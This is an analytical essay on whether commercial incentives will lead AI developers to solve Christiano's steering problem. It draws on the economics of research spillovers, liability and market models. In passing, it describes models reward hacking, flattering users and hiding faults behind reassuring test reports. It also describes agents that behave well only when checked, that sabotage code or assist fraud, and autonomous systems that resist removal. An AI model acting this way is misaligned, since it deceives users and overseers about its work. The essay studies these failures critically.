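# Do commercial AI developers have enough incentive to solve the steering problem without outside research?

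## The steering problem and the question of incentives

The steering problem is the open question of how to direct a machine's abilities towards what its user wants. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, posed it in 2014, when most AI research aimed to reproduce human abilities such as learning, planning and perception. He asked what people would do with those abilities once they had reproduced them. Without a solution to the steering problem, a machine might predict and reason as well as a person and still make a poor assistant.

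Companies that build and sell general-purpose AI models earn money when their products are useful, and the steering problem is about usefulness. These developers might therefore solve it without outside research, and researchers elsewhere might spend their time better on something else. Whether that is right depends on what the problem requires and on how much of a solution customers would notice and pay for.

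### What the problem asks

In *The steering problem*, Christiano asks whether someone with "black-box access to human-level cognitive abilities" could write a program "as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities". The full text is available on Arbital, a website that hosted explanatory articles about mathematics and AI.

A black box is a component whose performance one can rely on without knowing how it works. Real AI abilities are messier, but Christiano wanted something definite to reason about before they arrived. He measures each box against a particular person, whom he calls Hugh. A question-answering box takes a statement and returns a probability, and it counts as "Hugh-level" if its judgements are never predictably worse than Hugh's. A Hugh-level learning box labels new data at least as well as Hugh would, on average, after seeing examples. He also describes a box that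 acts in an environment for periodic rewards, and whose expected reward is as high as Hugh's.

The extreme case is a box that runs any algorithm in a single step. It would match Hugh at every task that anyone can state precisely, but Christiano still saw no clear way to use it to build a helpful program. If he is right, a developer's spending on raw capability does not automatically help with steering. He did allow that working out what we want from machines may be inseparable from getting them to do it, in which case capability and steering would advance together. He claimed only that nobody should feel confident that the problem will disappear on the way to human-level AI.

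Christiano defines "as useful as" most carefully. Let H be a black box that simulates Hugh or consults him while he works remotely. A project with some aim X can run as many copies of H as it can afford. A program P is as useful as Hugh for X if every project that uses H to accomplish X can be efficiently converted into one that uses P instead. The converted project must not cost much more, where cost includes time, computation and other resources, human labour, and significant extra side effects. Informally, he calls a program "as useful" without qualification if it passes this test for the tasks people care most about.

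Suppose a publisher could hire a thousand copies of Hugh to translate technical manuals, but uses P instead. If staff have to re-read every page, P fails the test because the new project takes far more human labour. If the translations are fluent but contain errors that nobody at the publisher can detect, P also fails, because the project has not accomplished X, even if the publisher is satisfied. An AI system is *steerable* if it reliably does what its user intends, including where the user cannot check the result. The commercial question is hard because of the cases the user cannot check.

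The drawbacks that Christiano's definition lists also affect different people. Slow work, heavy computation and extra staff burden the customer, who will complain to the developer about all of them. Side effects may affect someone who has never heard of the customer or the developer.

"Well-motivated" can mean one of two things. Christiano's easiest option is to require the program to match Hugh whoever he is, which means matching even the most helpful people. Alternatively, Hugh is well-motivated if he wants the user's project to succeed. On either reading, Christiano wants the solution to scale, so better black boxes should yield a better program, ideally far past the human level, where there is no human equivalent to compare it with.

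The steering problem is one formulation of part of *alignment*, the research field on making AI systems pursue intended goals. When Christiano announced *The steering problem* in a post, he wrote that it captures a large part of what people mean by AI safety, but certainly not all of it. For instance, people might accidentally introduce unwanted goals while building the human-level abilities. The steering problem excludes this danger because it assumes those abilities already exist as black boxes. Even a complete commercial solution to the steering problem would therefore leave some of the safety problem unsolved.

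### An AI that runs a conference

Christiano's own example is a capable AI with the task of running an academic conference. How should it use its capabilities to make decisions?

The organisers could try to write down exactly what makes a conference good or bad, but their requirements are complex and varied, and Christiano thinks a full specification would be time-consuming or impossible. Nothing in the specification would lead the machine to protect what they forgot to mention.

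Developers could instead have the AI imitate successful conference organisers, but it would then perform no better than the people it copies, even if it were capable of more. Christiano doubts it would reach even that level unless somebody explains which characteristics matter and why. For example, it might learn that a good organiser always books a certain hotel, but not that she chooses it for its wheelchair access.

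They could instead tell the AI to maximise their satisfaction with the conference, but the result would then depend on how they measured satisfaction. An extensive evaluation would add greatly to the cost of the event, while a superficial one, such as a form on the last afternoon, would produce a conference designed to score well on the form. Christiano compares this with delegation between people, where it is much easier to give a task to someone who cares about the outcome. He later argues more generally that, on a naive analysis, a reward-driven agent will do good work only where the person in charge can verify it, and will maximise whatever that person evaluates.

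Maximising measured satisfaction is also the approach closest to how developers now train their products. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model towards outputs that people rate highly. This can go wrong in ways similar to the conference example. One is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) classes it among the accidents caused by giving a system the wrong objective. Another is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when this is inaccurate or against their interests.

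A company's incentive to fix a failure depends largely on whether customers notice it and object. A *visible failure* is a fault that customers notice and dislike. If an AI planning a conference books two keynote speakers into the same room at the same time, the developer will soon hear about it. A *hidden failure* is one that customers can't detect or that pleases them. If the AI fills the programme with agreeable talks that get high ratings but teach nobody anything, customers are unlikely to complain.

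### An objection without an answer

Christiano next asks why anyone should work on the problem before human-level abilities exist. He gives six reasons, including that research fields are difficult to scale up quickly. He then lists four doubts to discuss in section 3: whether work done now is likely to be relevant, whether there is anything concrete to do, whether it would be better to wait for experiments, and lastly, "Are there adequate incentives to resolve this problem already?"

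Section 3 of the Arbital copy covers relevance, concrete work and why machines need autonomy, but it does not return to experiments or incentives. The Alignment Forum's copy of *The steering problem* has the same gap. Christiano's 2018 abridgement, *The Steering Problem*, repeats the question but omits section 3. No other full version of the 2014 document has been found. If Christiano wrote an answer at the time, it is in none of these copies.

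He comes closest to this question in the introduction, where he grants that there is "already pressure to write useful programs in addition to smart programs", and that some AI research studies how to communicate desired behaviour to machines. He adds that the available solutions apply only in limited domains or to weak agents, and that the steering problem is to close this gap. So he concedes that an incentive exists, but the gap is weak evidence about whether that incentive is large enough. The pressure may have been too weak to produce good solutions, or the machines of 2014 may have been too limited for good solutions to be worth paying for.

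Two other passages are relevant to the question, though neither addresses it. In discussing autonomy, Christiano argues that keeping humans in charge of every decision becomes too expensive as machines multiply. He imagines a million people overseeing a billion or a trillion human-level machines. Tasks that need no oversight would become ever more efficient, and without explicit coordination the more autonomous operations would probably outcompete the rest. By this argument, competition rewards companies for removing human oversight even if no one has solved the steering problem yet.

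In the other passage, Christiano argues that people with black-box access to human-level abilities could probably design autonomous corporations that maximise growth very effectively, since growth is easy to define. Such corporations could displace conventional competitors. They might also pay people to protect them or campaign to change policy, which could make them hard to remove even once they served no one's interests. Even enormous demand for effective machines could then leave the steering problem unsolved. Both passages are about a world that did not exist when he wrote them, and they show only that developers could profit without solving the problem.

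Some of what Christiano said later favours the optimists. In a 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said that people who build an AI will, on the face of it, probably build it to try to do what they want. He saw a reasonable chance that there is no real problem, and a reasonable chance that people could cope with a real one just by trying. The interview's summary also records a common view within machine learning that the field will solve problems as they come up. Christiano did not conclude that the work was unnecessary. He guessed that alignment failures would make the future about 10% worse in expectation, a number he said he had made up, and he thought very few people were working on the problem.

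A weak incentive may be enough if the steering problem is easy. In a follow-up, Arbital's *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano reported that the problem seemed much easier than he had anticipated once he had thought about it more explicitly, and he had candidate solutions for several kinds of ability. However, his candidate for question-answering systems was hard to test and relied on people behaving sensibly in very exotic situations. This is a commercial problem because a developer that cannot demonstrate a solution will struggle to charge extra for it.

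### Splitting the question

The question of whether incentives are adequate has three parts: whether developers gain from solving the steering problem, whether their gain is large enough and comes early enough compared with the benefit to everyone, and whether outsiders would add anything to what the companies do. A company can profit from steerable products and still invest far too little in them. Even then, outsiders may be unable to help, for example because they cannot study the relevant models.

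Suppose a research result costs $10 million and brings $100 million in total benefits, of which the company that pays for it receives 5%. That 5% is the company's *captured share*. The remaining $95 million is *spillover*, benefit that goes to rivals, customers or the public without payment. The company would get back only $5 million of the $10 million it spent, so it sensibly declines the project, though everyone taken together would have come out $90 million ahead. If nobody else pays for it either, the outcome is *under-provision*, meaning that less research is done than would be worth its cost if everyone's benefits counted.

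In general, with total benefit B, cost C and captured share s, a company that looks only to profit pays for research when sB > C. The research is worth doing whenever B > C. The projects that go missing are those for which

C < B < C/s.

A company that captures 5% of the benefit from its research will fund a $10 million project only if the project is worth more than $200 million to the world. If it captures 50%, the threshold falls to $20 million. These figures are invented, but they show why a small captured share does not by itself establish a shortfall in research. The incentive depends on how the company's gain from each project compares with the cost. If a steerable product were worth tens of billions of dollars to its maker, that gain would pay for a great deal of research even if it were a tiny fraction of the total benefit.

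Spillover is one kind of *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Externalities can also be harmful. A developer might sell a model that serves its buyer well but injures a third party. Since neither the seller nor the buyer bears that loss, neither has a reason to pay the full value of preventing it. Under Christiano's definition, such side effects make a program less useful, but they may not affect its price at all.

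Even a very strong commercial incentive to solve the steering problem could arrive late. Customers may not start paying for steerability in work they cannot check until they have already handed that work to AI, and by then it may be difficult to take back. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano expected this difficulty because people may have no comparably efficient alternative to the systems they already rely on, and may be unsure whether anything has gone wrong.

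How much outside research adds depends partly on how companies respond to it. *Displacement* occurs when a company cuts its own research because outsiders supply a substitute. If a foundation pays for ten researchers and a developer then moves four of its own to other work, the net gain is six researchers. If displacement were complete, outside research would add nothing to the total, though it might still matter who controls the results and whether they publish them.

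*Outside research* here means research that developers neither do nor pay for. Universities, non-profits, government institutes and independent researchers do it, but work that a university laboratory does on a developer's grant doesn't count. Research within the companies is harder to classify, because some staff chose their work to reduce long-run risk and not for its expected profit. The companies pay for this *safety-motivated work* as they do for any other. Christiano is an example of someone who does such work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists him at the University of California, Berkeley, with one co-author from Stanford, three from Google Brain and one from OpenAI. A later talk on the state of alignment research introduces him as a researcher at OpenAI. The careers charity 80,000 Hours asked him on its podcast how important it is that the best AI safety team ends up in the company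 with the best machine-learning team. The question concerns where people who already care about safety should work, and need not involve a company's profits.

Counting everything that developers publish on alignment would therefore overstate what the profit motive produces by itself. Leaving out all the safety-motivated work would probably understate it, because companies do pay for that work and presumably get something in return, such as better products, recruits or a good reputation. The ideal measure is what the same companies would have funded if nobody on their staff had cared about long-run risk, but no one can observe that.

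A researcher's motive also doesn't determine the value of the work. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, which credits Christiano with inventing RLHF, the interviewer asks whether he regrets it and whether alignment research is necessarily dual-use. Once a technique developed for safety also helps sell a product, a company has good reason to continue it as ordinary product work.

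## The argument that customers will pay for steerable AI, and the replies

Optimists about the market expect most alignment research to become ordinary product work, because customers want products that do what they ask. Their argument has three premises:

1. An AI that does not do what its user wants is worth less to that user.
2. Buyers notice, and they pay less or choose another product.
3. Developers therefore gain by fixing the fault, and they pay for the research this takes.

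Developers in that position would work on the steering problem without outside help.

### Versions from 2018 to 2026

Tobias Baumann (2018) argued in an EA Forum post, *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment*, that companies will have strong incentives to align powerful AI systems because a system that doesn't reliably do what its owner wants isn't economically useful. He put the probability of successful alignment at about 90% on his own reasoning, and at about 80% after allowing for the views of thoughtful people who were less hopeful.

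Baumann uses "narrow" alignment to mean that AI systems behave broadly as their operators intend. He allows for bugs like those in today's software, and he doesn't assume that the operators' intentions are good. He also gives reasons to think that money would buy a solution. Engineers can choose an AI's goals and internal structure, which no employer can do with an employee, and only one of many possible approaches has to work.

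However, Baumann expects the money to arrive "if and when it becomes apparent" that alignment is a serious problem. He thinks warning signs are likely, since researchers had already seen some machine-learning systems misbehave. His argument is weakest if nobody can see the worst faults. A commenter on the post also objected that the incentive might make AI useful only in the short term. An owner could get profitable work out of an AI with quite different aims by rewarding and punishing it, much as employers get work from people who don't share their values.

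Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, extended the argument to pressure from governments and the public in "Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment" (2023). He thought that a company's ability to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, could depend above all on whether the company could align it. He argued that nobody would allow a company to release a system widely thought to have a 10% chance of destroying humanity.

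He compared this to covid. In February 2020 society barely seemed to be paying attention, and a few weeks later America locked down. He expected the response to AGI to be intense and probably incompetent, but he thought even an incompetent one could keep a product off the market until its developer had a solution that almost everyone accepted. Even if this happened in only half of possible futures, he argued, alignment would still be enormously valuable to companies.

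Aschenbrenner wrote that companies were not on track to align superhuman systems, and he urged them to invest much more. If he was right, solving alignment offered companies a large reward in 2023, and they were not yet pursuing it.

More recent versions of the argument are about *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps without a person approving each one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that market forces will be the main reason people keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". A commenter on the forum LessWrong called alignment probably the biggest bottleneck on the commercial use of agents. Fortune (2025) reported an executive's view that security and governance were the main obstacle to wider deployment, and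 that companies were struggling to move from agents that look things up to agents that act.

Security and governance cover much more than alignment. A company may hold back an agent because hackers could hijack it, or because nobody has decided who is responsible for its mistakes. The Business Times' *Making AI trustworthy does not constrain growth* (2026) argues that enterprises won't hand their data and decisions to models they don't trust, but also that better alignment doesn't by itself make a chief executive more willing to connect an agent to payroll. She may prefer to buy access controls and activity logs. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect control to come largely from auditing, monitoring and fail-safes, with a limited role for the model's own alignment. These measures can make an agent safe enough to sell by restricting what it does. Under Christiano's definition, an agent that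 needs such restrictions is still less useful than a well-motivated person with the same abilities.

### What buyers lose and what they notice

There is good evidence that some alignment work makes a product more valuable. An *alignment tax* is what a developer gives up in performance, money or time to make a system aligned. *The case for a negative alignment tax* claims that this tax has been negative for nearly all leading models, and points out that GPT-4 is far more useful than the base model OpenAI made it from. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* lists ten studies as examples of safety techniques that also improve performance, although one is titled *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, which suggests that RLHF did have an alignment tax.

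*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines an *alignment windfall* as an investment that a company expects to help align transformative AI while also raising its profits within 3 to 12 months. Research that raises profits only after five years is not a windfall under this definition, however valuable it is to everyone else. The post's example of a windfall is RLHF. An early version of GPT-4 suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow AI progress, and would have been a liability to OpenAI. This example compares some alignment work with none, but a company setting next year's budget needs to know how much further work would earn, and the earliest improvements were probably the most lucrative.

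Customers also tolerate a lot of unreliability. *Your AIs don't do what you want* (2026) reports more than three thousand examples of reward hacking in everyday use, from minor inconveniences to losses of thousands of dollars. The post attributes the modest size of these losses to the small jobs people currently give AI, and predicts larger losses as people give it bigger jobs. For now, a developer may lose little by selling a model that sometimes cheats.

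Buyers may not notice faults in what a model produces. In *Aligned to whom?*, Ryan Lopopolo (2026) writes that he has never been happy with the software that models produce by default. As an expert engineer, he can see what is wrong with it, and this makes him less willing to trust the same models with accounting or law, where he couldn't see the faults. Someone without expertise in any of these fields would have no such warning. Lopopolo blames the training process, in which he says non-experts rewarded habits that an expert would have rejected.

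Businesses can test a product more thoroughly than individuals can, but perhaps not thoroughly enough. Gavin Aydelotte, interviewed in Glinska's *AI Agents Are Learning to Skirt the Rules* (2026), says that companies have no independent way to know how a model will behave under pressure, and that its behaviour can change between versions without notice. He has an interest in saying this, because he co-founded a company that sells tests of how models behave under pressure. The company is also mild evidence for the optimists, since its founders expect buyers to pay to find faults they would otherwise miss.

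Richard Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, gives a historical reason to expect that people will notice faults. He thinks the risks of new technologies usually become clear quickly, since cars, aeroplanes and railways killed people as soon as they came into use. He excludes medical and health discoveries, but these may be the best comparison for a fault that takes years to appear or that a user can't trace to its cause.

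Narayanan and Kapoor find that safer self-driving car companies have been more successful commercially. Waymo was cautious and leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive and had worse safety outcomes, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. In social media, by contrast, they think market forces were arguably too weak to align companies' revenue with the public good. They suggest this is partly because crashes are easy to attribute to a faulty vehicle, while social harms are extremely hard to attribute to a recommendation algorithm.

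Crashes are easy to see, so the comparison supports the customer-demand argument only for visible faults. Even for those, customer demand isn't the only pressure on developers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind, and regulators took that licence away.

The third premise, that developers pay to fix what buyers object to, is true of many faults but doesn't guarantee results. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* asks why reward hacking persists when everyone knows that one cause is leaky training environments, in which a model can score well on practice tasks without doing the work. The post assumes that developers could make these environments much less leaky. Perhaps the repairs would cost more than they would earn, or developers repair old leaks while new training tasks introduce others. In either case, a fault can persist even when customers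 dislike it and its cause is well understood.

### Removing the fault or removing the complaint

The main reply to the customer-demand argument is that companies profit from fixing visible failures and may also profit from hiding the rest. Soon after Aschenbrenner published his essay, critics argued that commercial incentives lead developers to build systems that appear to do what users want. One critic expected companies to put considerable resources into avoiding public embarrassments like the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, but not enough into studying models that deceive their overseers.

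Suppose a coding agent writes 1,000 programs and 100 of them are faulty. Customers notice 60 of the faulty programs and complain. One training method corrects 50 of those 60. Another corrects none but makes the faults in 50 of them too hard for customers to spot, for instance by teaching the agent to write reassuring test reports. Either way, the developer receives 10 complaints, but the first method leaves 50 faulty programs and the second leaves all 100. A company that judges its progress by complaints cannot tell the two methods apart and will choose the cheaper one.

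The numbers are invented. This can happen without anyone at the company intending to deceive. If raters can't tell a well-disguised mistake from a correct answer, training on their ratings will reward both. Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026) attributes cheating, overconfidence and sycophancy to relentlessly optimizing models for imperfect measures, such as user approval and completion rates on simple tasks.

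Hidden failures can also be serious. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes case studies in which leading models acting as agents sabotaged code and assisted fraud. A customer who can't read code would be unlikely to notice the sabotage.

Competition between developers might help if their models have different faults. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) considers a market in which no single model has to be aligned with the user. It assumes that some weighted average of the AI companies' *utility functions*, which represent what someone wants by assigning a number to every outcome, comes close to the user's own. If one adviser favours shares too much and another favours bonds too much, a saver whose ideal lies between them may be able to get good advice by consulting both. But if every developer trains its model to please people, no average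 of the models' aims will include the candour the user needs. The assumption is most likely to fail for faults that all developers have the same reason not to fix.

### How Cotra separated alignment from product work

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, answered a version of the customer-demand argument in 2021. She had proposed that alignment researchers take existing models that could outperform people at some task and make them as useful as possible. For example, the language model GPT-3 had probably learned enough about illness to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but when asked for advice it tended to imitate a random internet user. Cotra recognised that getting the best advice out of it sounded "suspiciously close" to maximising profit, and she gave three ways profit-seeking work would differ.

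Companies would often enlarge a model when that was a cheaper way to improve results, whereas the researchers she had in mind would keep the model the same size and learn to get more out of it. Companies would also choose the easiest profitable tasks, especially those where matching human examples was good enough or where software could score the results automatically. They would rely on fixes based on their knowledge of one task, as self-driving car companies did, and would have little reason to look for general methods that would still work on a model a hundred times larger.

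Cotra's own proposal shows how much the two kinds of work can differ. In *sandwiching*, as she called it, researchers choose a model that could become more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. For instance, they might first train a coding model with feedback from expert engineers, then try to match the result using only feedback from people who can't program, perhaps by having other models explain the code to them. A company that could hire the engineers would have no commercial reason to do without them. The exercise is useful because models may one day be better than every available expert, which would leave everyone in the position of the people who can't program.

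She also guessed that commercial and other projects using human demonstrations and feedback might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year at the high end, and other alignment research tens of millions. She thought most commercial spending on AI went to narrow applications, such as self-driving cars, or to enlarging general models. These were rough guesses about 2021 and should not be read as estimates of current spending. She suspected that very few commercial projects, if any, resembled the ones she proposed. She thought even RLHF might have taken another year or so to reach the same stage without Christiano.

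Of Cotra's points, the distinction between easy and difficult tasks is probably the most outdated, since companies now want to sell agents for work that is long and hard to check. Her point about task-specific fixes also needs some qualification, because a developer with customers in every trade can't write a special rule for each one and so gains more from general methods than a self-driving car company would. If it expects to release a much larger model next year, it will also want methods that still work on that model. But it has no commercial need for a method that works on tasks beyond human experts' abilities until it has a product that does such tasks. Even then, it needs one only if customers can notice the difference, or if someone else holds it responsible for faults that customers miss.

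### What agents and the law might change

The optimists' best reply is that agents will turn many hidden failures into commercial problems. Najwa Aaraj (2026), who runs the Technology Innovation Institute, points out that agents now update records and act inside live business systems, which changes the evidence companies need before they can trust them. An accountant may catch a wrong figure that a chatbot suggests, but if an agent enters the figure, pays the supplier and files the tax return, the mistake will eventually reach someone who objects. The longer people leave an agent unsupervised, the more they stand to lose from its hidden faults, and the more they should be willing to pay for an agent without them.

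Narayanan and Kapoor add that a company won't give a system important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it anything important to do.

This argument works well for a robot that takes instructions too literally, but less well for an agent that behaves properly only when someone is likely to check, because such an agent would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and note that developers have advantages in detecting it, such as being able to examine a model's internals. They may be right, but developers still need a reason to look for it, and customers may never discover some failures, such as a market analysis that leaves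 out the best option.

Legal liability could give developers a reason to make AI steerable where customer demand can't. In Glinska's interview, the business student Colin Graham says that companies remain responsible for what their agents produce, and that blaming the agent won't hold up in court. A customer who has to pay for an agent's mistakes will demand a better agent or a contract that makes the developer share the cost. Liability can also protect people who never bought the product, whom the customer-demand argument leaves out.

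But liability also depends on detection. Suppose a hidden fault causes $1 million of harm each time it occurs, and the victims trace it to the developer in one case out of ten. If courts award only the actual harm, the developer expects to pay $100,000 per fault, and it won't spend $500,000 to prevent one. To make the expected payment equal the harm, courts would have to award $10 million in each case that reached them. Courts also can't collect more than the developer owns. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly acknowledge that a careless company's eventual failure is little consolation if the company is big enough to cause a catastrophe first.

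Regulators can act before anyone proves harm. Narayanan and Kapoor want safety regulation to fill the gaps that market forces leave. In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Vasant Dhar and João Sedoc (2026) call for legislation combined with self-monitoring by companies, because they think hard guarantees from the technology are practically impossible. Such rules could make developers care about failures that customers never see. However, regulators need tests to find those failures, and it would be unwise to leave the design of the tests entirely to the companies that have to pass them. If the optimists have to rely on regulation, they may also need some outside research.

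### Observations that would favour each side

The most direct test would be to have experts recheck work that customers have already accepted. Researchers could repeat this with each new generation of models and compare the faults that customers had reported with those that only the experts found. If both kinds became rarer at a similar rate, the optimists would have good evidence that companies are fixing more than customers ask them to. If only the reported faults declined, that would favour their critics. Researchers would have to keep the difficulty of the work constant, since customers give better models harder jobs.

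Sales would provide another test of the customer-demand argument. If it is right, buyers will pay more for a model that has passed independent tests in areas they can't judge for themselves, and a developer will lose business when outsiders expose a fault that its customers had missed or enjoyed. If customers mostly ignore such news, developers have little to gain from finding the next fault themselves. Research budgets would also help test the argument, particularly whether companies pay for anything like sandwiching when no safety-motivated employee is pressing for it.

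The evidence so far is mixed. According to a summary of Ryan Greenblatt's post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), models show worse misalignment on tasks that are hard to check than on coding work that is easy to grade, as the critics would predict. But Greenblatt also expects this kind of failure to improve substantially over time. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he first wrote for colleagues at the developer Anthropic, Evan Hubinger judged most current language models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Comparing easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks at one moment can show that hidden failures exist, but researchers would need to follow those failures over several generations of models to find out whether customers' money is reducing them.

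## What economic models predict

Economists' standard reason for expecting companies to underfund research is that some of the benefits spill over to others. Models of AI markets add further reasons, and a few reasons to expect the opposite. None of these models can forecast how much developers will spend on steerable AI. They are useful mainly because their assumptions are explicit, so a reader can change one and see whether the conclusion still holds.

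### A company that captures 30% of the benefit

A company can only accept or decline a single project, but it can usually choose how much to spend on research. In this hypothetical example, spending x million dollars on making AI steerable is worth 20√x million dollars to society as a whole. The square root gives research diminishing returns, so quadrupling the budget only doubles the benefit.

The best budget for everyone is the one at which an extra dollar brings one dollar of benefit. With a budget of x million dollars, an extra dollar brings 10/√x dollars of benefit, so the best budget is $100 million. It produces $200 million in benefits, for a net gain of $100 million.

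A company with a captured share of 30% receives only 6√x. Each extra dollar brings it 3/√x dollars, so it stops at x = 9. In general it spends

x = 100s²,

where s is its captured share. It captures 30% of the benefit but spends only 9% of the best amount.

Comparing the two budgets exaggerates the world's loss if the most valuable results are also the cheapest to find. Here, the company's $9 million produces $60 million in benefits, a net gain of $51 million, or slightly over half of what is attainable. The missing $91 million of research would add a net $49 million.

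How far the company falls short depends on how quickly returns diminish. If benefits grew with the fourth root of spending, a company with a 30% share of them would spend about 20% of the best amount. If they grew with spending to the power of three quarters, it would spend less than 1%. Nobody has measured this curve for alignment research, and it may look different for a problem that needs a new idea than for one that needs more testing.

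Higher stakes don't close the gap between what the company spends and the best budget. If every benefit doubles, to 40√x, the company spends $36 million instead of $9 million, but the best budget rises from $100 million to $400 million, so the company still spends only 9% of it. A developer's large safety budget is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it spends enough.

The captured share also varies with the kind of failure. Suppose that spending x million dollars on repairing visible failures produces a benefit of 20√x million dollars, and that the same formula applies separately to hidden failures. A company that captures 50% of the first benefit and 5% of the second will spend $25 million on visible failures and $250,000 on hidden ones. An average captured share for all alignment research would hide this difference. The example leaves out outside funding, which might add to the company's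 spending or replace some of it.

### How much companies capture from research in general

When the company in the example stops at $9 million, one more dollar of research would bring the company $1 and society as a whole $3.33. Economists call the company's gain the *private return* and the total gain the *social return*, and they try to estimate the ratio between the two for real companies.

The estimates are difficult because one company's research can help other companies by giving them ideas or hurt them by taking their customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects using data on US firms. They treated firms that patent in similar fields as close in technology, and firms that sell in the same industries as close in the market. Research by one firm should help another that uses similar technology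 but sells different things, and hurt one that uses different technology to sell similar things. To check that research caused these effects, they used differences in federal and state tax breaks, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others.

The spread of ideas outweighed the loss of customers, and social returns were at least twice private returns. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019), an update with data to 2015, estimated a social return of 58% on additional research, about four times the private return of 14%. The working-paper version, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (2018), reported that the ratio had risen from three to four.

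These ratios imply that companies capture roughly 25% to 50% of the value of their research, so the invented 30% is at least plausible for research in general. In the example, a company in this range would spend about $6 million to $25 million, when the best amount was $100 million. The estimates apply to small increases in research beyond what companies already do, and don't show that all their research has the same ratio.

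Government research seems to have high returns too. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) puts the gross social return on public research outside defence at 140% to 210%. This is encouraging for funders of outside research, but it doesn't show how much of the returns on their own research companies capture.

The company figures may not carry over to AI. They come from publicly listed US firms that held patents, and they average over every kind of research those firms did. An alignment method may spread more easily than a patented machine part, particularly if its inventors publish it or move to a rival. But a developer that keeps its method secret may capture more of the benefit than an ordinary company would, and a very large developer can use one result across an enormous number of sales.

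The estimates are based on outcomes such as productivity, patents and market value, which would mostly leave out benefits to people who never bought the product. If alignment research prevents harm to the public, the developer could capture far less than 25% of the full benefit.

Companies can also spend more on research than is good for society. Lucking and colleagues point out that this would happen if research mainly moved customers from one firm to another. They found that this effect was smaller than the effect of ideas spreading between firms. But a developer that advertises a safer model might gain mostly by taking its rivals' customers, which would give it a reason to invest that has little to do with the public benefit.

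### One developer and several competing clients

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one developer supplies a language model to several competing client firms. The clients might be travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. This does not harm the developer directly, but the developer can charge more for a model that causes fewer accidents.

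The companies act in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each client bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each client decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The clients compete by choosing how much to sell.

Each company looks ahead to the later steps when it makes its choice. A client's cost for each unit it sells is

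c₀ + L/N^β,

where c₀ is the cost with a perfectly trained model and L is the penalty for accidents that more training could prevent. N is the effective amount of safety data, and β describes how quickly more data reduces accidents. A client's own data count in full. The developer's data are more general and fit the client's work less well, so n data points from the developer count as only n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If the client adds k points, N = k + n^ρ.

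A client keeps adding data until the next point costs as much as the accidents it would prevent. Suppose that this happens at N = 100 and that ρ is one half, so the developer's points are worth the square root of their number. If the developer collects 324 points, they are worth 18 of a client's own, and each client adds 82. If it collects 3,600, they are worth 60, and each client adds only 40, so the chatbots are equally safe in both cases.

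The cost of reaching the same level of safety depends on how much data the developer provides. Suppose there are ten clients, and a data point costs a client $12 and the developer $1. If the developer provides 324 points, the industry spends $10,164 on safety data. If it provides 3,600, the industry spends $8,400, the lowest possible total for that level of safety. The developer's data is so valuable because all ten clients benefit from it.

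The developer may still choose 324, because it pays for its data before it negotiates and then receives only part of what the data save its clients. Suppose its bargaining power gives it 30% of that saving through a fixed subscription fee. Its decision is then mathematically the same as the company's in the first example, and it collects 9% of the best amount. The clients would be better off if they jointly paid the developer to collect more, but each bargains separately, so no such deal emerges. Fees that rise with use tend to make the shortfall worse.

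In this case the developer's underinvestment wastes money but does not reduce safety, because clients compensate by adding safety data of their own. If clients find that too expensive, the developer's choice alone determines how safe the product is, and accidents can increase when the developer receives only a small share of the benefit.

Clients, by contrast, generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer chatbot accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from other agencies. It gains from those sales, but the other agencies' losses offset the gain. Under Tsoy's formulas, with ten clients, moderately similar products and β = 1, each client aims for twice the safety data that would maximise the industry's total profit.

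The clients are not necessarily too careful for society's good. In the same case, their target is only about 3% above the level that maximises the sum of profits and consumers' gains from trade, and that measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix and finds that it doesn't always raise the best level of investment, because safer models lower costs, which increases sales, and some accidents happen however much data anyone collects.

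When Tsoy extends the model to several developers whose clients find it difficult to switch, competition lowers fees but does not change safety investment. Moving existing liability from clients to the developer also changes only the fees, because the developer passes the cost on. New liability usually raises investment, provided that investment can prevent most of the accidents.

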